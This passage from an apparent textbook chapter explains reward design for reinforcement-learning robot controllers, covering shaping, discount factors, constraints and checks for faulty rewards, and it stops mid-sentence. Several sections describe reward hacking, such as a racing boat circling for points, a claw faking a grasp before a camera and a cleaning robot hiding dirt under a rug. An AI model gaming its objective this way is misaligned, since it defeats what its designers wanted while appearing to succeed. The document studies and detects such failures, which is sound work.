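The main argument for using fewer terms is that each one adds a weight to choose. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, so the designer can fix one weight and tune the rest relative to it. Scaling can change the best policy in methods such as soft actor-critic, which add their own bonus for random actions. Trying every combination of three values for each remaining weight takes 6,561 training runs with nine terms and over a billion with twenty. Nobody searches that thoroughly,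 so the weights in a long reward have not been fully tested against each other.

These experiments show that a short reward can be enough, but not that a long one does worse. When Jeon and colleagues used only the eight basic terms, their robots ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Adding terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs fixed this. But raising the weight of the upright-torso term well above its tuned value made running worse, because a running body has to lean and sway. A reasonable practice is to start with the task terms and a few penalties, and to add a term only when training produces a fault that the term would correct.

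### Adding scores or multiplying them

When a reward adds its terms, a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Suppose three requirements are each scored between 0 and 1, and one policy scores (1, 1, 0.1) while another scores (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). Both have a mean of 0.7, so a sum with equal weights gives them the same reward. Their products are 0.1 and 0.343, so multiplying the scores gives the balanced policy a clearly higher reward. The LIGO controller's reward multiplied its scores for this reason.

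Multiplying the scores also makes a gain in the lowest score increase the reward more than an equal gain in any other. For the policy that scores (1, 1, 0.1), raising the last score to 0.2 doubles the product. If the scores were added instead, a gain of 0.1 in any of them would increase the reward by the same amount.

The drawback of multiplying scores is that a policy gets no credit for progress on other requirements if it fails one completely. The scores (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.9, 0.9) both have a product of zero. The product also shrinks as more scores are multiplied. For example, ten scores of 0.7 multiply to 0.028. It helps to use scores that approach zero gradually without reaching it, and to take a root of the product. The cube roots of 0.1 and 0.343 are 0.46 and 0.7.

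The return still adds up the products over time, so a policy that meets every requirement on nine steps and fails completely on the tenth averages 0.9. Multiplying the scores therefore does not protect a plant that one bad step can break.

### Paying for progress

A bonus for getting closer to the goal is an obvious way to make a sparse reward dense. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

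Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row raises the reward for those moves to 2, while a move back still gives −1, so moving back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. Without discounting, doing this forever eventually earns more than reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, moving back and forth forever is worth 51 points and going straight to the goal is worth 103, so the best policy still goes to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the figures are 501 and 106, so the best policy moves back and forth and never reaches the goal.

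The cure is to charge for retreat what the bonus pays for progress. A move back then costs 4, and a round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general rule. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the term

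F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, the discounted sum of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. Later potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

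Shaping changes the Q-function from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action in each state doesn't change.

When a run ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) may depend on how the policy ended it, so a robot could gain reward by falling in a place with a high potential. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state removes the term, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus of this kind can make a worse policy optimal on some plant, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the plant that rules this out.

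The ideal potential is the optimal value function itself. For the example plant with cost x² + u² and no discount, that is Φ(x) = −1.952x². The shaped cost of a step is then

x² + u² + 1.952·x(t+1)² − 1.952·x²

By the definition of P, this has a minimum of zero for every x, and u = −0.794x achieves it. A learner that looks only one step ahead would therefore find the best rule for the whole future. Nobody knows the value function in advance, but a rough guess at it can still shorten the learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-based shaping and Q-value initialization are equivalent*, proved that for basic Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting the Q-values at Φ instead of at zero, so Φ acts as a first guess that the learner can later correct.

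On a real problem, the potential form may help more with tuning than with learning speed. Jeon and colleagues trained their humanoid ten times with the torso, height and symmetry terms added directly, and ten times with the same terms in potential form. It learned only slightly faster with the potential form. This may be because they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which judges actions by their summed results over many steps. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) observes that most of the shaping cancels in such sums. The potential form had a clear advantage in tuning, because performance changed much less when the team varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value.

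Because training was unstable, they departed from the theory by leaving γ out of the shaping term, using F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while still discounting the return. With γ = 0.99 in the term, a robot that stays in a state where Φ = 1 loses 0.01 at every step, and an improvement in Φ of less than about 1 per cent counts as a loss. Without it, the discounted sum of the shaping terms contains, apart from the constant, (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which is the direct form of the term with a hundredth of the weight. This fits their results, in which the direct height term held the body at 0.596 metres, close to the 0.6 target, while with the potential form the robot ran at 0.639.

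*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes shifting the whole potential by a constant, a correction that keeps the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the shaping term is then positive when Φ rises from −0.5 to −0.496, as it should be. But staying at −0.5 now also earns a small positive reward, so no constant gives the right sign everywhere.

### The discount factor is part of the objective

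Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the discounted return, even if that policy lets the plant run away. Take the example plant with the cost x² + R·u², where R is the weight on effort. With discounting, the Riccati equation and the gain become

P = 1 + 1.44·γ·R·P/(R + γP) and K = 1.2·γP/(R + γP)

For R = 100 and γ = 0.8, the solution is P = 25. Substituting it back gives 1 + 1.44 × 0.8 × 100 × 25/120 = 25. The gain is K = 24/120 = 0.2, so each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The optimal controller therefore exerts effort forever but only keeps the state constant.

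| γ | P | K | State multiplied each step by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.101 | 1.099 |
| 0.8 | 25.0 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 36.9 | 0.299 | 0.901 |
| 0.99 | 46.2 | 0.376 | 0.824 |
| 1 | 47.1 | 0.384 | 0.816 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, the optimal controller makes the closed loop unstable. No training algorithm can fix this, because a better algorithm only gets closer to that controller. Model predictive control with too short a horizon failed in the same way on the same cost function, because both methods give too little weight to what happens later.

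*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) describes a change of variables that shows the cause. Multiplying the state and the action at step t by (√γ)ᵗ turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one for a plant with √γ·A and √γ·B in place of A and B. The optimal rule stabilises this scaled plant, but it guarantees only that the true plant's state grows by less than a factor of 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.8 this permits growth of up to 11.8 per cent a step, because the discount shrinks the penalty on a growing state faster than the growth can increase it.

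The smallest safe γ depends on the cost as well as the plant. With the cost x² + u², the example loop stays stable down to γ = 0.16. As the weight on effort grows, this threshold rises towards a limit of 1/1.2, or about 0.833.

For a linear plant with a known model, an engineer can compute the closed loop and check whether it is stable. Control theorists have also sought conditions that need only the value function, since that is what a critic estimates. Gaitsgory and colleagues prove stability if the optimal cost from every state is less than 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible cost of a single step from that state. This condition is very cautious. For the example plant it requires P < 1/(1 − γ), which holds only for γ above about 0.978, although the loop is stable from 0.8 upwards.

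de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, derive a less cautious test for linear plants. For the example plant it reads

γ²P²/R + 1 − (1 − γ)P > 0

At γ = 0.8 the left side is 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, so the test gives the exact boundary here, but it is less exact with more variables. In a two-variable example, the test guarantees stability from γ = 0.30 upwards, while an older condition required 0.97. The loop is actually unstable only between 0.02 and 0.12. Below 0.02 it is stable again because that plant is stable without any control, and a controller that gives the future almost no weight applies almost no control.

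Nonlinear plants have weaker guarantees. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under assumptions about the plant and the cost, the optimal policy brings the state from any chosen bounded region to within any chosen distance of the target if γ is close enough to 1. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a counterpart for plants with random disturbances, in which the state keeps returning to the neighbourhood of the target. Both results concern the optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates.

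Raising γ is the simplest fix, but it makes learning harder because the critic has to predict further ahead. Seo and colleagues got better results with γ = 0.97 for walking and 0.99 for following a recorded dance. One compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training, as in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026). For the example plant, doing nothing has a finite discounted cost when γ is below 0.694, so a search can start in that range without a stabilising rule. Each time the rule improves, γ can be raised slightly.

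The other fix is to build the cost function on a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that some available action can always reduce. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, this makes the optimal policy stable near the target despite the discount. The designer must first find such a function, which requires knowledge of the plant.

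The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. At the 100 steps a second that Jeon and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 halves the weight of a reward every 0.69 seconds. Running the controller at 200 steps a second with the same γ would halve that time, so γ would have to rise to 0.995 to keep the objective the same. Knox and colleagues therefore treat the discount factor, the time step and the termination rule as parts of the problem specification, which a paper should report along with the reward.

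### Limits instead of penalties

Some requirements are limits. For example, a motor may overheat above a certain average power, but how much it uses below that level doesn't matter. A penalty on power fits this requirement poorly, because it still lowers the reward when the motor is cool and may lower it too little when the motor is hot. In a constrained formulation, which includes the limit directly, the goal is to find the policy π with the largest return J(π) among those for which C(π), the expected total of the limited quantity, is at most d.

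The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit back into a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·[C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two updates. The policy moves to increase L, and the weight λ moves by a small step η in proportion to the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·[C(π) − d])

λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit, giving the cost more weight, and falls when the policy stays below it. If λ reaches zero, the penalty disappears.

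For the example plant without discounting, suppose the task is to minimise the total of x² from x = 1 while keeping the total of u² at or below 0.5. With λ = 1 the problem is the original regulator, which uses 0.754 of effort, so λ rises. It settles at 7.4, where the gain is K = 0.515, the effort is exactly 0.5 and the total of x² is 1.88. If a were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same limit would lead to λ = 1.6. An engineer who chose the weight by hand would therefore have to retune it for the new plant, but could leave a limit of 0.5 unchanged. If someone set the limit for the original plant below 0.44, the minimum effort needed to stabilise it, λ would rise without end, a clear sign that the specification is impossible. A fixed penalty would give a sluggish controller instead of that warning.

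This form of constraint limits only the expected total, so individual runs can exceed it. It does not suit a limit that the plant must never cross. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) compares a limit on the expected total with a hard cap on each run in a toy problem. A cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid earns a point whenever a dirty cell stops looking dirty. It can carry the dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The cost is 1 for each hidden piece, plus 1 if the robot ends the run still holding dirt. The points in this grid always equal the pieces delivered plus the cost. A hard cap on the cost, enforced by forbidding actions or ending the run, would therefore guarantee that deliveries fall short of the points by no more than the cap.

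The experiment used a fixed penalty of λ = 2. The trained robot hid two pieces and delivered none without the penalty, but hid none and delivered two of the four with it. The evidence is slight, since it comes from a single layout, and the method also mixed demonstrations of honest cleaning into every training batch.

The penalized robot still had a cost of 1, because it finished the run holding a third piece of dirt. Discounting may partly explain this. The robot gets its point when it picks up the dirt, but the penalty of 2 for not delivering it comes only at the last step. With Osei's γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes 14 or more steps later counts for less than 1 point at pickup.

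## How rewards go wrong and how to detect it

The cleaning robot earned its reward by hiding dirt under a rug. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward while performance on the real task stays poor or gets worse. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of reward hacking and sorts them by what needs fixing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the problem was the reward, which was the game's score. The trained boat never finished the race, but circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the simulator has a bug or lacks a rule that everyone took for granted, so the designer has to fix the simulator.

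Human judgement can fail in the same way as a written reward. In one experiment, people watched a robot claw through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. After training on these judgements, the claw hovered between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

### A wrong reward or unfinished training

A policy can behave badly without hacking its reward. Training may have settled on a policy that earns less of the specified reward than the intended one would. In that case, the remedy is more exploration or longer training, and changing the reward may only hide the problem.

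*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how alike the two failures can look. Its example is a five-by-five grid with the start in one corner and a goal worth +10 in the opposite corner, eight moves away. Two squares are pits, each four moves from the start. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the run, every other move earns −0.1, and γ = 0.95. Jueng changed the reward for reaching a pit from the usual −10 to +5 and trained with Q-learning ten times. Every trained policy walked into a pit. The result was the same with a reward of +20.

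The returns show that the causes are different. From the start, the best route to the goal and the best route to a pit with reward R are worth

goal: 10γ⁷ − 0.1·(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) = 6.38

pit: Rγ³ − 0.1·(1 + γ + γ²) = 0.857·R − 0.285

Walking into a pit and going to the goal are equally good at R = 7.774. At R = 5 the pit is worth 4.00, less than the goal, so the trained policy is suboptimal under its own reward when it enters the pit. The pits are closer than the goal and end the run, so the agent rarely got far enough in training to learn what the goal was worth. At R = 20 the pit is worth 16.86 and walking into it is optimal, so the fault is in the reward rather than the training. Jueng reports first mistaking the R = 5 case for reward hacking.

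Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a walking robot, but the same comparison works with any better behaviour a designer can produce. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run that shows the fault, changing it just enough to remove the fault, and computing the return of both versions. If the faulty run scores higher, the reward needs changing. If the corrected run scores higher, training failed to find a better policy, although the reward may still favour some other fault that nobody has tested.

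The comparison has to use the same discount factor as training. Without discounting, the pit in Jueng's grid becomes the better choice only when its reward R exceeds 9.6, so a reward of 8 or 9 would wrongly look safe.

### Why almost every proxy can fail

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and asked when a proxy reward can do no harm. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if a policy change can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward.

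Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less, so the proxy and true reward are hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, they are unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

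Allowing random policies makes this seemingly safe proxy hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Over the set of all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same score. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Small changes to a random policy can shift those frequencies in many ways, so unless one of the two conditions holds, some change raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

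Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem and proves a similar impossibility result for learned models of a plant, where the exception for finite lists does not apply.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. A sensible proxy can fail in this way because training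 takes the policy into situations where nobody checked the correlation.

### How the failure appears during training

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards.

In one traffic task, the true reward depended on average commute time and the proxy reward on average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the people on the ramp were stuck.

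As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of them it fell suddenly, when the behaviour changed at a certain network size. A smooth trend in small experiments therefore does not guarantee that the true reward will not fall in a larger one. A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not guarantee it either, since the two were strongly correlated in most of the cases.

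The type of flaw in a proxy may affect whether the true reward falls as the networks grow. It fell for one of the four proxies that gave the right quantities the wrong weights, three of the four that used different quantities to stand for the goal, and the one that measured speed only near the merge. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and longer training lowered the true reward on another of the wrongly weighted proxies.

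Later work tries to limit reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* introduced a penalty on policies that visit different states from the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy reward itself and proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal policy for the repaired reward is no worse than the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. After rescaling the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the policy maximises

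r·E[proxy] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[proxy]²)

Here χ² measures how much the policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. If r = 1, only the proxy counts. As r falls, the penalty for moving away from the base policy grows.

On tasks that included Pan's traffic, pandemic and insulin problems, this method gave better worst-case returns than the earlier penalty, partly because it trains for the worst case. It needs a value of r, which nobody knows in advance, and its guarantee does not cover states the base policy never visits. When the reward is a weighted sum of known terms, the worst-case weights also show which terms a given policy is most likely to be exploiting.

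### Rewards that fit only one training method

A reward can also work well with one training method and badly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

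A reward in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team chose each number from nine values and discarded the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learning agents ten times on each reward, varied the discount factor and the learning rate, and ranked the rewards by the task metric.

A reward that ranked well under one training setting did not reliably rank well under another. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.11 between those at learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. One reward scored about 12,600 with γ = 0.99 and 94,300 with γ = 0.8, averaged over 1,000 runs.

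The team also compared 107 rewards across four algorithms. The correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other pairs. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but smaller than it first appeared.

These scores add up performance over all of training, so a low score may mean that the agent learned slowly, not that it ended with a bad policy. The results show only that a reward's usefulness for learning depends on the method, not that the reward describes a different task for each method.

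Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The simplest reward, given only when the agent was not hungry, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Only 14 of the 30 submitted a reward whose optimal policy solved the task for every placement of food and water.

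The most common mistake, made by 83 per cent of participants, was to grade each condition by how good it seemed. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This ranking is reasonable, but using these values as rewards makes drinking water forever the best policy, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step without looking for food.

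Of the 22 participants whose rewards the team could assess for overfitting, 15 had dropped a reward that did much better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad test of overfitting, since a participant may never have intended to use that algorithm, and all of these results come from one small grid world. Even so, they are a good reason to retest a reward after changing the discount factor or the algorithm. They also show why it is unfair to compare two algorithms using a reward tuned on only one of them.

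### Checking a reward before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that can find some reward faults without training anything. They developed the checks on published rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
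| Order of preference | A run that people agree is worse has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Loopholes | Trained policies share a fault that increases the return |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about appears nowhere in the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The team adjusted the reward until one algorithm learned well |
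| Incomplete specification | The paper leaves out the reward, discount factor, time step or termination rule |

To check the order of preference, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine papers gave enough detail to compute both undiscounted returns. In seven, the car that crashed scored higher.

The check on risk tolerance uses a third run, in which the car arrives safely. It finds the probability p of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return G:

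G(parked) = p·G(arrives) + (1 − p)·G(crashes)

Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 10 points, staying parked is worth 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway totals −90. Driving and staying parked then earn the same on average when the probability of a safe trip, p, is 0.9, which means nine safe trips for every crash, or one crash per 95 km. Any car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving. For the break-even rate to be one crash per million kilometres, the trip with the crash would have to total about −1,000,000.

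Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a crash rate 2,000 times as high as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues accept that, early in training, a penalty of a million points can teach the car never to move. To avoid this, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or strengthening the penalty gradually, as Seo and colleagues did for walking. Either way, the final reward still reflects the risk that people would accept.

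### Rewards written by language models

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. This is slow work, and many recent systems give it to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, compares such systems on a common benchmark called BIRD. Most of them follow the same loop:

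1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes one or more rewards as short programs.
2. The system checks that each program runs. Some systems also check that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures.
3. The system trains a policy on each reward.
4. It scores the policies, using either the benchmark's own measure or a vision-language model that looks at frames from a video.
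5. It keeps the best reward, or several good ones, and sends feedback to the language model for the next round.

Eureka (2024) generates a batch of rewards in each round, keeps the best and revises it using statistics on how each term changed during training. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of its eight rewards led to a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, while the worst led to one that never succeeded.

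The team reimplemented 14 methods and compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards, did best overall, and the others mostly performed too similarly to rank. Later rounds helped less than early ones, probably because they mainly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms.

They then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, over nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

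- judging a policy at the point in training where its own reward was highest, instead of at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

With 30 comparisons, one of these results could be due to chance. However, simple additions helped in combination. The team added five choices to an existing method that ranks rewards by a vision-language model's ratings, and the new version beat the original. A version that ranked by the benchmark's reward instead came first overall. Both versions kept their rankings when the team excluded the tasks used in development.

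Policies that scored higher did not always behave the way people wanted. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 humanoid policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and many of the robots flailed wildly.

To test whether this was an artifact of training, the team wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The benchmark thus gives high rewards to movements that are neither walking nor crawling, although this does not prove that a normal gait would earn a lower reward.

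The most worrying case was a simulated robot arm that scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN, which is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Video does not show force, which limits how well a person or a model can judge a policy from it. The human raters' completion scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on the assistive tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid ones. The vision-language model differed most from the benchmark on high-scoring policies, where its average error was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the raters. Some of that gap may come from errors in the benchmark, given what it rewarded in the humanoids. Still, using such a model to choose between rewards will get harder as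 the policies improve.

The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. On clips that both rated, their scores had a correlation of 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for completion. The humanoid result is firmer than this suggests, because 70 of the 73 ratings gave the lowest possible score for naturalness. The 3 kN figure was measured and doesn't depend on the raters.

### Proxies outside the reward

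Other quantities besides the reward can stand in for what people want. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes four such proxies in training a walking robot: the reward, the gate that decides when to make training harder, the statistic that summarises a test, and the reference motion that the robot copies. The evidence comes from one author, one simulated humanoid and one training seed. It shows that these proxies can fail and how to recognise when they do, but not how often they fail.

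Bora had removed the penalty on turning the waist because the settings came from another robot, which turns with its hips. The trained policy then held the waist at its 45-degree limit on every step. This problem wasn't apparent from the logs. The reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected policy, and the robot fell in 2.8 per cent of runs instead of 5.3. The two rewards aren't strictly comparable because they contain different terms, but the lower fall rate would have convinced most people that the policy worked. If no term in the reward involves a joint, even a slight benefit from moving it one way can push it all the way to its limit.

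Another fault came from the shape of the tracking term, a bell curve that many walking rewards use. With a command to stand still, the term was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the speed in metres per second. This curve is flat at the top, so a slow drift barely lowers the reward. If drifting adds 0.8 points per m/s by making balance easier, the total reward is highest at about 0.1 m/s instead of zero. Adding a penalty proportional to |v| removes the flat top, and in Bora's simulation it reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

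**The curriculum gate.** A curriculum makes the task harder as the policy improves, and the gate is the test for moving up. The robot was learning to lift one leg, and the gate let it attempt a larger movement whenever its tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but if it did so for 30 per cent of the motion, it added only 1.03 × 0.3/10 = 0.03 radians to the average. Even a miss of 8 radians, more than a full turn, for the same time would have passed if the other joints had tracked perfectly.

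The gate raised the difficulty seven times, as fast as its rate limit allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the floor. A gate that always opens gives no information about whether the policy has learned the skill. It might be right every time, so a gate that never blocks an increase is worth checking but not necessarily faulty. Bora's fix was to test the largest error of any moving joint and require the lifted foot to leave the ground. The BIRD team saw the same symptom in a screening test, which rejected none of about 600 rewards, and removed it.

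To test a walking policy, Bora simulated many robots at once and gave each a sudden sideways change in speed. After a push of 0.5 m/s, 88 per cent fell, but only 50 per cent fell after a push of 2 m/s from the same side. All the robots had started together and were walking in step, so each push reached every robot at the same point in its stride. The test therefore measured how vulnerable the robot was at that one point, and simulating more robots would only have made that measurement more precise.

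Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than one gait cycle. The percentages below are for 32 robots and combine four push directions.

| Push | Fell while walking | Fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Larger pushes now cause more falls, as expected. The 88 per cent figure may still have been correct for that moment in the stride. An average over random times can hide such a weak point, so the fall rate for each part of the stride is worth reporting too.

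Exploration noise can also distort a test. During training, the robot's foot reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target height. With the noise switched off, the policy did not lift the foot at all. The height had come from random ankle movements that tipped the foot onto its toe. A separate summary reported the largest push the robot survived in at least one direction, so it did not show a fall rate of 38 per cent in another.

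**The reference motion.** The leg-lift motion the robot had to copy respected every joint limit, but it put the centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot. Any robot that followed it slowly would fall over. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none of them taught the robot to stand on one leg, because the root problem was the motion itself. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 0.02 metres of where it should be. Playing back the repaired motion was then enough to keep the foot off the ground throughout.

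### A checklist

Most of these tests need a few extra simulations or data the team already has. The two that require retraining take more compute and are worth doing before a long final run.

| Test | Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a few runs whose order is obvious, before training | A worse run has the higher return | A missing term or a wrong weight |
| Compute the failure rate at which acting and doing nothing score the same | The rate is higher than people would accept | Too small a penalty for failure |
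| Score a simple script that clearly doesn't do the task | It earns a high return | A reward that pays for something other than the task |
| Plot the task metric next to the reward during training | The reward rises while the metric falls | Reward hacking |
| Correct a faulty run slightly and compare the returns | The faulty run scores higher | A wrong reward |
| The same comparison | The corrected run scores higher | Unfinished training or too little exploration |
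| Retrain with another discount factor or algorithm | A different reward now works best | A reward that fits only one method |
| Retrain with a larger network | The behaviour changes and the task metric drops | A flaw that weaker training had not exploited |
| Log every joint angle and contact force | A joint stays at its limit, or a force is dangerous | A quantity missing from the reward |
| Count how often a gate or filter refuses | It never does | A threshold that cannot detect failure |
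| Switch off exploration noise | The success disappears | A result that came from the noise |
| Push each robot at a random time | The fall rates change a lot | A test that measured one moment in the stride |
| Play back the reference motion without the policy | The robot falls at once | A motion that the robot may be unable to perform |

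## Building the simulator and allowing for its errors

A robot that chooses an action 50 times a second would have to run continuously for 231 days to collect a billion samples, and an untrained robot would spend much of that time falling over. A simulator can run many copies of the robot at once, and simulated falls cause no damage. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a post by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes collecting years of simulated experience in a few hours.

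The drawback of training in simulation is that the policy learns to control the simulator instead of the real plant. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between the simulated plant and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in a policy's return between the two. No simulator closes the reality gap completely, but a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can still have a small performance gap. A small performance gap is not enough by itself, because a robot that never moves may score equally badly in simulation and in reality.

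### Fitting a model to measurements

System identification means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces measurements. For the example plant with noisy data, the value of a with the smallest squared prediction error is

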